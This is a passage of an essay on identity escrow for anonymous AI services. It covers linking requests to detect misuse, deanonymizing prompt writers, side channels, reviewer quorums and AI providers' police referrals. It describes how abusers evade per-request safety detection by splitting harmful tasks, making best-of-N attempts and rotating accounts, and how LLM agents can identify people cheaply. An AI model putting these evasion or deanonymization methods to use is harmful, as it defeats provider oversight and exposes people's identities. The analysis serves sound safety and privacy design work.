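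## Linking requests: what detection needs and what prompts give away

Some misuse consists of requests that a provider would normally answer. Someone who wants help with a task the model would refuse can break it into ordinary questions, ask them separately and put the answers together elsewhere. Someone else may make a harmless request so many times that the volume is the abuse. A detector that scores one exchange at a time misses both, so providers also link related requests. An escrow scheme can allow this while keeping names hidden, but the more of a customer's text a provider can link, the more likely it is to guess the name without asking any reviewer.

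### Misuse that no single request shows

The largest documented cases involve distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, doing it to Claude without permission. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, a request any business might make. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

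Later campaigns were larger. In June 2026 Anthropic told two US senators about copying by people linked to Alibaba, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million exchanges. Dividing the published totals by the number of accounts and days gives a rough daily rate per account.

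| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 6 |

Many office workers send a chatbot 26 requests a day, so a limit on each account's use would have caught little of the copying, except on Alibaba's busiest days or if the traffic was very uneven. Anthropic instead linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other data attached to the requests. Linking accounts was harder where the copying ran through resold access, because one reseller managed over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

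Fraud can look just as ordinary. A studio in China used Claude to play invented users on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to the model read like those of a normal companion app, and Anthropic found that neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any single exchange.

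Criminals also use models for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of accounts, very likely in Cambodia, that wrote to victims but also translated messages between staff and drafted internal announcements. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. In OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the accounts behind an influence campaign asked ChatGPT to extract usernames from text and to remove hyperlinks, a request from which nobody could infer a propaganda campaign.

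Linking requests by account fails when the offender keeps changing accounts. In OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it. OpenAI's system for detecting cyber abuse found the activity anyway. A provider also can't see requests sent to other companies' models. The dating studio used such models to suggest replies and edit pictures, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who also used more than one AI model.

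We can't tell from these cases how much misuse a provider would miss without linking requests. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and says they are not typical. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). When Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, it picked those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Offenders who left a long trail in one account were presumably more likely to be included than those who left a single conversation.

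### What a provider loses without links

Under escrow, a provider would still know who had registered. It could notice 5,000 new accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards, as in one of Alibaba's pools, and close them before they sent anything. It would also see the prompts, and could notice the same template arriving 50,000 times. But it couldn't tell whether those prompts came from the 5,000 accounts or from 50,000 people who had copied a popular template from a website.

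A provider can usually link requests within a conversation, because chat software resends the earlier exchanges with each new prompt. Full unlinkability therefore hides only which conversations come from the same user. The provider could still see someone talk a model into something harmful over twenty turns, but not someone who asks for it in twenty pieces across separate chats. It would also miss best-of-N attacks that start a new chat for every attempt.

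Innocent customers lose something too, because reviewers can't use a security student's nine ordinary conversations to clear the one that looks dangerous.

### Linking some requests but not others

The customer's software could attach a pseudonym to each request and change it every midnight. It would hash the date to get a group element *B* and send *N = Bᵘ*, where *u* is the secret in the customer's credential. The zero-knowledge proof that comes with each request can also show that *N* was computed with the right *u*. *N* stays the same all day, but the next day's date gives a different *B* and so a different *N*, and nobody without *u* can match the two. This requires a credential with one lasting secret, as in a group signature. With single-use credentials, the pseudonym would change with every request.

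The small group from the earlier examples shows one way this can go wrong. The customer's secret is 3, and the provider's register contains *P* = 2³ = 8. If *B* is 4, the pseudonym is 4³ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. But 4 is 2², so the provider can square the 8 in its register and also get 18, without knowing the secret. The software must therefore compute *B* itself, using a hash function that doesn't reveal which power of *g* it has produced. It should never accept a *B* from the provider.

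With a daily pseudonym, a provider could detect a best-of-N attack that makes hundreds of attempts in an hour, but the method would work less well against slow projects. Anthropic describes a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting bird flu to mammals. A daily pseudonym would have split that record by day. If reviewers identify the sender of one request, the provider also learns who sent everything else under that day's pseudonym, including any questions about an illness or a divorce.

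A pseudonym for each topic or level of risk could last longer than a day. The software would hash "biology, December 2026" instead of the date, so the provider could follow a customer's biology questions for a month without connecting them to anything else. This suits fields where intent is hard to judge from the text. After several cases of dual-use biology, Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone can't separate good uses from bad, and that providers also need information about accounts and institutions.

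If the provider assigns topics after reading the prompts, however, it could label them all "biology" and link them. It would be safer to have customers opt in to a restricted service and have the model refuse high-risk questions everywhere else. Even then, the topics that worry a provider are often the ones on which customers least want their prompts linked. If domestic violence counted as a risk topic, Maria Lopez's question about leaving her husband would carry the same pseudonym as every other question she asked about him that month. This kind of linking would also miss the copying campaigns, because they were mostly about programming and reasoning.

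A provider can use a counter to detect excessive use while keeping normal use unlinkable. Suppose the limit is 500 requests a day. The software gives each request a ticket numbered from 0 to 499, mixes the date into the ticket's hash, and proves that the number is in range. A 501st request that day would have to reuse a number, and the provider would recognise the repeated nullifier. In Crapis and Buterin's scheme for anonymous credits, using a ticket twice also reveals the customer's key *k*.

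That would expose much more than the excess requests. Every nullifier is a hash of *k* and a ticket number, so a provider with *k* could recompute all of the customer's nullifiers and find their past requests in its logs. Deriving a separate key for each day would limit the damage to that day. More simply, the provider could refuse the repeated ticket and learn only that somebody has reached the limit. Either way, the counter does nothing about 25,000 accounts that send 26 requests each.

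The reviewers could also link requests without naming anyone. For one investigation, they would jointly create a secret exponent *z*, raise both parts of each encrypted identity to the power *z*, and decrypt the results, which would give *Pᶻ* instead of *P*. With *z* = 5, the two encrypted identities from the earlier example, (16, 6) and (6, 1), become (6, 2) and (2, 1). Both decrypt to 16, so one customer sent both requests. In a group of realistic size, nobody could recover the registered 8 from 16 without *z*. No single reviewer should know *z*, because that reviewer could then test every *P* in the register. The method also requires a customer's *P* to stay the same across requests.

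Letting reviewers link requests intrudes least on ordinary customers, because no requests can be linked until a quorum of reviewers has a reason to look. Reviewers could find out whether 50,000 similar prompts came from 50 accounts or 50,000, but they could only test an existing suspicion. To catch people who split dangerous work into harmless-looking parts, a provider needs lasting pseudonyms, which are easiest to defend in a restricted service for high-risk fields.

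### How prompts identify the people who write them

Even without a pseudonym, a provider can compare prompts with older ones whose writers it knows. Pham and colleagues tested how well this works on over 175,000 real conversations from more than 25,000 users. Nearly all came from WildChat, a collection of chats with OpenAI's models. The other 3,989 came from SWE-Chat, in which 146 developers or projects worked with coding agents, mainly Claude Code. The researchers kept only the users' side of each conversation and removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the coding chats. The median text was 45 words long in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

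The test simulates customers who all switch to an anonymous service on the same day. Pham and colleagues sorted each collection by date and treated the most recent quarter as anonymous, while the attacker knew who had written the earlier conversations. A Google model turned each conversation into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that places texts with similar content close together. In the simplest attack, the attacker found the closest known conversation to each anonymous one and guessed that the same person had written both. If the match wasn't convincing enough, the attacker made no guess.

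Some of the anonymous users had no earlier conversations in the known set, so any name an attack gave them was wrong. The researchers set the threshold so that at most 10% of these users were given a name. At that threshold, the attacks correctly identified at least one conversation for about 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing did so for at most 5% and 1%, respectively.

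The gap between the two collections partly reflects the size of the tests. Only about 30 people in the SWE-Chat test had a known history, so 50–75% means roughly 15 to 23 people, and each person changes the result by about three percentage points. The WildChat tests had between 500 and 1,500 known users and far more candidates to confuse them with. SWE-Chat users also had nearly four times as many conversations each. The 10% result is the better guide to a large consumer service, but the higher figure suggests a greater risk for developers who return to the same project every day.

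Both results count a user as identified if the attack correctly matches *any one* of their conversations, which favours the attacker when people write a lot. If each conversation independently has a 5% chance of a correct match, someone with 20 conversations has a 64% chance of being identified, even though 19 of the 20 may remain anonymous. The measure is reasonable for customers, since one identified conversation may be the one that matters, but it doesn't mean that a provider could put names on 50–75% of the conversations. The false acceptance rate works the same way, so a stranger counts as falsely identified after one wrong match.

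Older records helped the attacker less, but accuracy stayed well above chance even when a quarter or half of the collection lay between the known conversations and the anonymous ones. Giving the attacker more history didn't reliably help, because it also added candidates. An existing provider that launched an escrow service would still have years of named chats from the customers who switched to it. Offering to delete those chats when customers switch would protect them more than most changes to the cryptography.

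Pham and colleagues also tried to group conversations by author without naming anyone, which unlinkability should prevent. They scored the groups with BCubed F. For each conversation, precision is the share of its group that the same author wrote, and recall is the share of that author's conversations that are in the group. If someone wrote four conversations and two of them are grouped with two by other people, precision and recall for those two are both one half. The F score combines the averages of precision and recall, and a perfect grouping scores 1. The clustering methods scored about 0.45–0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4–0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1–0.3 for naive groupings. A provider could use such groups to look for coordinated misuse, but many of the links would be wrong.

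Rewriting the prompts made little difference to how many users the attack identified. One tool changed the style to formal prose in the active voice. Another, from the Open Anonymity Project, replaced names and places with placeholders and removed quirks such as emojis and catchphrases. Neither tool changes the topic of the conversation, and an embedding mainly captures the topic. A defence also has to work on every conversation, because the attacker needs only one failure to identify the user.

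A harsher method replaced words at random, with a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It left about 40–50% of the SWE-Chat users identifiable, and a model judging the results rated 53% of the rewritten conversations unusable. Pham and colleagues designed a defence that adds a message telling the embedding model that the conversation is about something else, such as beekeeping. It disrupted the grouping more than the other tools did, but a provider that knows about this defence can look for the added message.

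### When the attacker can read and search

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had AI models work as a human investigator would, reading someone's writing, listing the clues, and searching for a person who fits. They removed names and direct links from descriptions of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and gave the descriptions to an AI agent with web access. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, and about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

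A smaller test used data more like an AI provider's logs. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews that its AI conducted with 125 scientists. The agent tried to identify the 33 who discussed their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine of those correct, though they had no certain answers to check against. The scientists had described particular projects, which can be matched to published papers that name them.

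To measure the attack at scale, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. One model summarised each person's posts, embeddings produced a shortlist of 100, and two further models chose a candidate and checked the match. The results below give the share of people the attack found when it made only confident guesses.

| Method | 90% of guesses right | 99% of guesses right |
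|---|---|---|
| Older statistical matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embeddings alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embeddings, then models that reason about the shortlist | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These people were probably easier to find than people who try to hide, because they had linked their own accounts publicly. Those links are how the researchers knew the right answers. In preliminary experiments, Pham and colleagues got no improvement from having a model reconsider their matches. A few dozen words of instructions to a chatbot may simply contain fewer clues than years of forum posts.

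People are easier to identify when there is more of their text to compare. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in different communities, Lermen and colleagues matched 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In both cases 90% of the guesses were right. The main privacy risk of a lasting pseudonym is therefore that it links scattered prompts into a profile. One prompt might mention a town, another an employer, and a third a child's illness, and a monthly pseudonym would let the provider connect all three to one person.

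The attack is also a harmful task that divides into innocent steps, namely summarising, searching and ranking. Lermen and colleagues therefore doubt that AI companies could detect it.

### Clues in the timing and the bill

A provider can link requests without reading them closely. In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, the former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that the provider can see how long each reply is, how soon it began, how fast the model generated it and how large a refund the customer received. Someone who always pastes in long contracts and gets short answers leaves a recognisable pattern that software could use to group their requests.

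Shared memory is another source of clues. To save work, servers often keep the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. In one version of vLLM, widely used software for running models, this timing difference was enough to tell almost perfectly whether two requests shared their first few words. The developers have fixed that flaw, but an operator doesn't need timing because it can see what its own server has stored.

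The engineer proposed fixed price classes. A customer would pay for a reply of up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens (short pieces of words), with similar classes for the prompt, and get no refund. All requests in a class would look the same on the bill, and if the server also padded its replies, their timing would look much the same too. The engineer estimated the extra cost at 20–40%. Another participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's scheme thought the overhead would be closer to a hundredfold. This participant had to allow more than $5 for a request that cost a cent on average, because a model's reasoning may take 100 tokens or 100,000. Fixed classes therefore suit short chats much better than agents that run for an hour.

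Payments can also reveal who customers are before they send a prompt. If somebody deposits $100 and a new anonymous customer appears two minutes later, it is easy to guess that they are the same person. Customers can make this harder by buying credit well in advance, but few will bother unless their software does it for them.

Unlinkability is still useful despite such leaks. The participant who objected to fixed prices argued that if content and timing link 80% of someone's requests, the other 20%, perhaps on a completely different subject, stay anonymous. An earlier reply to Crapis and Buterin gave the example of someone who asks about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government. If the provider can't link the two questions, it can't use the first to find out where the person who asked the second eats.

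### When the provider guesses a name

A provider that can read prompts will therefore be able to identify some customers without a quorum, and no one outside the company would know. A rule against trying to identify them would help only if auditors could inspect what the provider runs on its logs. Technical limits that leave the provider less text to compare are stronger. It could delete old named chats, or process prompts in an enclave that releases only flagged ones.

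Such a guess is poor grounds for punishing anyone. Suppose 1,000 customers of an anonymous service have earlier chats under their own names and another 9,000 don't. At the rates Pham and colleagues found for WildChat, the provider would correctly name about 100 of the first group and wrongly name about 900 of the second. At least nine in ten of the customers it named would have the wrong name on at least one conversation.

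Lermen and colleagues give the general formula. If a share *π* of the anonymous people are in the attacker's records, the share of guesses that are right is

*π·T / (π·T + π·M + (1 − π)·F)*,

where *T* is the share of recorded people the attack names correctly, *M* the share of them it mistakes for somebody else, and *F* the share of unrecorded people it names at all. Take an attack with *T* = 50%, *M* = 2% and *F* = 1%. If everyone is in the records, 96% of its guesses are right. If one person in ten is, 82% are right, and if one in a hundred is, only 33%. The provider seldom knows *π*, so it can't be sure how far to trust a match. An attacker can compensate by guessing less often. In one Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find, the attack could still find about 9% of those people with 90% of its guesses right.

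Even an accurate match shows only that two texts resemble each other. Two colleagues on one project may write nearly identical prompts, and someone who wants to frame a colleague can imitate that colleague's prompts. A customer linked by resemblance has no good way to disprove the link, whereas reviewers can check a signature and a decrypted identity step by step.

A provider that suspects Maria Lopez might ask the reviewers to confirm only whether a request was hers. They could do this by dividing *E₂* by her registered *P*, raising both parts of the result to a secret random power and decrypting it. The decrypted value is 1 if the request came from her account and a meaningless number if it didn't. A provider allowed to repeat this check could go through the register one customer at a time until it found a match, so each check should require the same evidence and vote as a reveal.

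## Choosing who votes on a reveal and how many must agree

The encryption guarantees that nobody learns a name until *k* of the *n* reviewers agree, but it can't make the reviewers careful or independent. Someone has to choose them, set *k* and *n*, and determine what they see and how long they have to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic already decide alone when to report a customer to the police, and their record suggests which mistakes a vote could prevent.

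### What a vote filters out

Suppose each reviewer approves a reveal with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least *k* of *n* approve is

*P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ*, added up from *j = k* to *j = n*,

where *C(n, j)* is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*.

If a reveal needs approval from at least three of five reviewers, and each reviewer independently approves 5% of innocent cases by mistake, the panel reveals the sender in about 0.12% of innocent cases. There are ten ways to pick three reviewers, so the chance of exactly three approvals is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113%. Four or five approvals add only 0.003%. If each reviewer approves 80% of real cases, the panel reveals the sender in about 94% of them.

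The detector in the earlier example raised 10,000 false flags and 90 true ones a day. This panel would reveal about 12 of the innocent accounts and 85 of the guilty ones. About seven in eight reveals would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred flags. Still, the panel would name more than 4,000 innocent people a year. Changing the quorum would change these results, even with the same reviewers.

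| Quorum | Innocent accounts revealed a day | Guilty accounts revealed a day | Individual reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 500 | 72 | 10,090 |
| 2 of 3 | 73 | 81 | 30,270 |
| 3 of 5 | 12 | 85 | 50,450 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3 | 66 | 50,450 |
| 4 of 7 | 1.9 | 87 | 70,630 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.06 | 77 | 70,630 |

At five minutes each, 50,450 reviews a day would occupy about 525 people working eight-hour days. The panel could save over a third of the work by closing each case as soon as the result is certain, usually after three refusals. Adding the second detector described earlier would save far more, because it cuts the queue to 81 true and 100 false flags, which need only 905 reviews a day. At the same error rates, the panel would name an innocent person about once every nine days. But the false flags that get past two detectors are the ones that look most like abuse, so reviewers would probably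 get more than 5% of them wrong.

Almost all the wrongful reveals come from three-to-two votes. In the original queue, these votes reveal about 18 guilty and 11 innocent accounts a day, so only 62% of those reveals are correct. Votes of four to one or better reveal 66 guilty accounts a day and an innocent one about every three days. A designer could send only the three-to-two cases to a second panel of five. That would take about 150 extra reviews a day, and the two panels together would reveal 84 guilty accounts and 0.3 innocent ones a day.

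For this to work, reviewers must vote before they release any decryption shares. In Cerberus, reviewers vote by releasing their shares, so once three have approved, anyone who holds those shares can decrypt the name without waiting for a second panel.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These figures depend on reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that 500 of the 10,000 innocent prompts look abusive to anyone who reads them, and the other 9,500 look harmless to everyone. Each reviewer still gets 5% of innocent cases wrong, but the panel now names 500 innocent people a day, as many as a single reviewer would. Adding more reviewers or a second panel wouldn't reduce that number.

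Even if the reviewers all copy one colleague's verdict in only one case out of ten, and decide independently in the rest, the number of innocent people named rises from 12 a day to about 60. Reviewers should therefore not see each other's votes until everyone has voted.

A shared employer has a similar effect. If two of the five reviewers work for the same company and always vote together, requiring three approvals out of five gives exactly the same error rates as requiring two out of three, so the reviewers name 73 innocent people a day. If three always vote together, the other two can't change the result. Appointing people with opposite views doesn't cancel out their bias either. If one reviewer always approves and another always refuses, the result depends on whether two of the remaining three approve, so the reviewers again name 73 innocent people a day.

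Incentives can affect all five reviewers at once. *Why Forcing AI Companies to Report Violent Threats Might Be a Mistake* (Unpublished) argues that a legal duty to report threats would push companies to send police many ambiguous cases out of caution. Reviewers who feared blame for staying silent would face similar pressure. If that pressure raised each reviewer's rate of wrongful approvals from 5% to 20%, the panel would name 579 innocent people a day, 50 times as many as before.

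Whoever runs the scheme can measure these errors by mixing test cases with known answers into the queue. If two reviewers each wrongly approve 50 of 1,000 innocent test cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, those mistakes should overlap on only two or three cases. If they overlap on thirty, the second reviewer adds much less protection than the formula implies.

### Who could hold the shares

The provider's staff know the product and can respond quickly, but the provider may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit, and managers can overrule their staff. Wang and colleagues' interviewees trusted paid moderators more than community volunteers, so customers might accept some staff on the panel, but the provider should hold at most one share.

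Rival providers have trained reviewers too, but they would be reading prompts from a competitor's customers, and those prompts may contain source code or business plans. They also face much the same public pressure as the provider whose flags they are judging. If two companies sat on each other's panels, each would have a reason to approve the other's requests.

Civil-society bodies don't depend on the provider's sales, though some may depend on its donations. Their missions can make their votes predictable. A child-protection charity might approve nearly every reveal, while a digital-rights group might reject nearly all of them. Few of these bodies have enough staff. At five minutes a case, each shareholder would need about 105 full-time readers to review 10,090 flags a day.

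Judges are used to weighing evidence and hearing both sides, but they could handle only a much shorter queue, such as the cases in which other reviewers have already voted for a reveal. A serving judge is also part of one country's government, while the customers may live anywhere. (A judge who votes on a panel is doing a different job from a court that orders a reveal.)

In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab calls for more people with mental-health and police experience to help write the rules for detecting harm. Some of them should also vote, at least on threats of violence. A reasonable panel of five would give one share each to the provider, a victims' organisation, a digital-rights group, a body of crisis clinicians and a retired judge. No two members should have the same employer or main funder. The provider shouldn't be able to dismiss members for how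 they vote, and their pay shouldn't depend on it.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user wrote about gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the messages, and roughly a dozen employees debated whether they pointed to real violence. The company's leadership decided not to contact the Canadian authorities and banned the account, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *After Tumbler Ridge, the Carney government needs to lead on AI regulation* (2026). On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told police about the account only after the shooting, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported.

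O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Reviewers had found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for referring an account to police. OpenAI had since made the criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention the target, means or timing to ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account.

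A quorum would probably not have done better if all five reviewers had applied OpenAI's old rule. Suppose the rule was so strict that each reviewer had only a 20% chance of approving a case like this one. A panel that needs three votes out of five would then approve it about 6% of the time. If a looser rule raised each reviewer's chance to 80%, the panel's chance would rise to 94%. The wording of the rule therefore matters more here than the number of reviewers.

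A quorum would, however, have taken the decision away from OpenAI's leadership. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* objects that American companies made such safety decisions alone, with no Canadian regulator able to scrutinise them. Outside reviewers would check the provider's decisions only if cases reached them, and a provider that can dismiss its detector's flags before anyone else sees them can still keep a case quiet. Serious flags should therefore go straight from the detector to the panel, and the enclave described earlier could ensure that they do.

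More votes would not have given anyone more information. Police already knew about the attacker's mental health crises and about guns in the home, as Unpublished points out, while OpenAI had only the chat and had not yet discovered the attacker's second account. Nobody could have connected the chat to what police knew without a name. Under escrow, voters would have to decide whether to reveal the name before they could check what police knew.

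A panel could partly avoid this problem by voting twice. The first vote would disclose the name only to a small crisis team, which could check it against police or health records where the law allows. The second would decide whether to pass the conversation on. More innocent people would be identified to the crisis team, but fewer would be visited by police. The crisis team would need a strict rule against keeping files on people it had cleared.

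### Anthropic's reports to the police

Anthropic has made the opposite choice in several cases. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which relays police records obtained by the San Francisco Standard, in 2026 the company reported at least nine threats against its staff and offices to San Francisco police. Five came from conversations with Claude or its customer support service. In all five, Anthropic gave police identifying details about the user, even when its security staff doubted the threat. The table shows three of these cases and a Florida case described in *Florida woman arrested after Anthropic reported her Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026).

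| Case | What the user wrote | How Anthropic's staff judged it | What the user said later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma, June | would come to the office with a pistol | credible, after a background check found a history of violence | was angry about software glitches; Anthropic was right to report it |
| San Francisco, July | would bomb the headquarters that afternoon | not credible | declined to answer questions |
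| San Francisco, August | had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights" | the employee who spoke to police wasn't worried for his own safety but wanted a record | was joking |
| Florida, September | would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and later had a new gun | severe enough to report | used AI like a "diary" |

The speed of reporting varied. Anthropic reported the July bomb threat the next day. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the August user wrote on a Friday afternoon and the company told police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. That user had not been arrested or charged by early September. The Florida woman sent her first message at 5:10 on a Saturday morning. Automated monitoring flagged her statements, a human review team read and reported them, and deputies had arrested her by the following Wednesday. Prosecutors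 charged her with a felony.

In the three cases from the police records, Anthropic was the target of the threat and also decided whether to name the person who made it. The company has reason to take threats seriously. Days after the August messages, according to Brinsa, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. But the target of a threat is poorly placed to weigh its own safety against a customer's privacy, so Anthropic's reviewer on an escrow panel should step aside in such cases and let the others decide. If three of the remaining four reviewers must still approve, the panel's chance of approving a real case falls from 94% to 82%, so a substitute from another institution would be useful.

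A quorum might have refused to name the July user, whom an Anthropic analyst didn't believe. The Oklahoma case is harder because the employee judged that threat credible partly from a background check, which would have been impossible while the user's name was encrypted. A panel would have had only an angry message about a pistol. Here too, a first reveal to a small crisis team might help, although a criminal record would be weak evidence of what someone intends to do next.

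Brinsa complains that nobody outside Anthropic can see who decides, how quickly or by what threshold, because its policies cover only what it may do. He doesn't argue that the company should have kept quiet in August or September. He also discusses *AI Accomplices?*, a November 2026 paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. In it, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno examine what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta say on their websites about such decisions.

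### How many referrals there are

OpenAI reported on 30 October that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is a little over two a day, compared with 97 reveals a day in the worked example. A scheme that allowed reveals only for threats to life could therefore be far smaller than one that also covered fraud and hacking, although the referral count doesn't show how many conversations OpenAI's staff had to read to find those cases.

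They also don't show how often the staff were right. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but Rijo notes that it didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it hasn't promised to include any of these figures. Even a count of arrests would leave out people like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whom reviewers considered and decided not to report.

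A post on michaelgeist.ca (2026) proposes that companies publish their standards for escalating a case, along with yearly totals of disclosures to governments and police. An escrow panel could also publish the number of flags it received, how the votes split, and how many revealed customers turned out to be harmless. It should publish its results on the test cases too, because only in those cases does anyone know the right answer in advance.

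### What each reviewer should see

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), its trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns in the user's behaviour over time. Escrow reviewers could see the exchange and the conversation without learning a name. They could see behaviour over time only if the scheme links a customer's requests, which makes it easier to guess who the customer is.

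The people voting on a reveal need the model's replies as well as the prompts. One referral that OpenAI cites as a success concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil, where the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet. Rijo reports that the farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his prompts, without ChatGPT's replies. According to Common Dreams, police in the August case in San Francisco received no transcript, so they had to rely on Anthropic's description of the threat.

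Reviewers should see the signed conversation and its replies, along with the rule the customer may have broken. If they are asked only a vague question such as "is this dangerous?", they may apply their own standards. They should see the detector's score only after they have voted, because if all five see a score of 98%, they are likely to repeat the detector's mistakes.

Even without a name, a prompt may contain an address or an employer. Software could hide such details, let a reviewer uncover them one at a time, and log each request. It should hide them cautiously, because the name of a school may be what makes a threat credible.

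### Deadlines and emergencies

Reviewers can take a week to vote on a phishing email, but not on a shooting planned for that afternoon. Letting two reviewers decide in an emergency would in effect lower the quorum to two for every customer. Nobody knows in advance which requests will turn out to be urgent, so the customer's software would have to encrypt every identity a second time, under a key that any two reviewers can use. Those two reviewers could then decrypt any customer's identity.

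An emergency path should therefore shorten the deadline but keep the same quorum. This requires enough reviewers to be awake. The panel approves 94% of real cases if all five reviewers respond, 82% if four respond, and 51% if only three do, because all three must then agree. To handle a threat that arrives at 5:10 on a Saturday morning, each institution would need somebody on call, preferably with a colleague in another time zone. If the deadline passes without three approvals, the name should stay encrypted. Otherwise a provider could get a reveal by sending cases when it knew the reviewers were asleep.

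Governments will use the emergency path too. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy*, OpenAI (2026) may disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI reports that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 requests for the first half of 2026. OpenAI evidently didn't accept the label "emergency" as sufficient grounds for disclosure, and reviewers should likewise ask to see the evidence.

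The power to reveal who sent old requests should also expire. Reviewers could create a new key each month and destroy their shares of the old one after, say, three months. With a quorum of three out of five, the old identities become unreadable once three reviewers delete their shares, even if the other two keep theirs, because two shares aren't enough to decrypt anything.

### Which mistake is worse

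An innocent person whose name comes out may lose their privacy, their account or their liberty. When reviewers keep a guilty person's name encrypted, the harm falls on whoever that person goes on to hurt. A panel can't avoid both errors, so someone has to decide how to weigh them. If naming an innocent person does harm *I* and staying silent about a guilty one does harm *S*, a reveal is worthwhile when the chance of guilt is greater than

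*I / (I + S)*.

If naming an innocent person is as bad as missing a guilty one, the chance that the person is guilty must be above 50% to justify a reveal. For a crude phishing email, naming an innocent person might be nine times as bad, which raises the threshold to 90%. In the worked example, a three-to-two vote is right 62% of the time, which is above the first threshold but well below the second. A four-to-one vote is right 99% of the time, which is above both.

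In this example, lowering the quorum from three out of five to two would catch only four or five more real cases a day, while naming another 214 innocent people. Three remains the best choice unless failing to reveal a real case is more than about 46 times as bad as a wrongful reveal. For a planned killing, it may be much worse than a wrongful reveal, and some people will put it far above 46 times as bad. They might still hesitate to lower the quorum, because police who receive hundreds of mistaken reports a day may not get to the real one in time.

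The shares can enforce only one quorum, so a sensible scheme would set it at three for threats to life and add a written rule requiring four votes for anything less serious. Three reviewers could break that rule, but the published vote totals should reveal it.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warns against focusing narrowly on mandatory reports to police. It argues that such reports are a last resort that takes effect only once harm is imminent, and that requiring them would mean large-scale surveillance of private conversations. Escrow reduces the surveillance problem by keeping names out of the review, but it doesn't make reports take effect any earlier.

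### Hearing the customer before a reveal

OpenAI lets people appeal bans, but its April 2026 account of its procedures describes no appeal against a referral to the police. An appeal after the referral couldn't undo the disclosure of the customer's name. Under escrow, the customer could respond while still anonymous.

After a provisional vote for a reveal, the reviewers would publish *E₁*, the first part of the encrypted identity, on a public list. Other people would see only a random-looking number. The customer's software would check the list each day and alert the customer to a match. The customer could then send a statement with a zero-knowledge proof that they know *r*, the random number used to compute *E₁ = gʳ*, which only the software that made the request should know.

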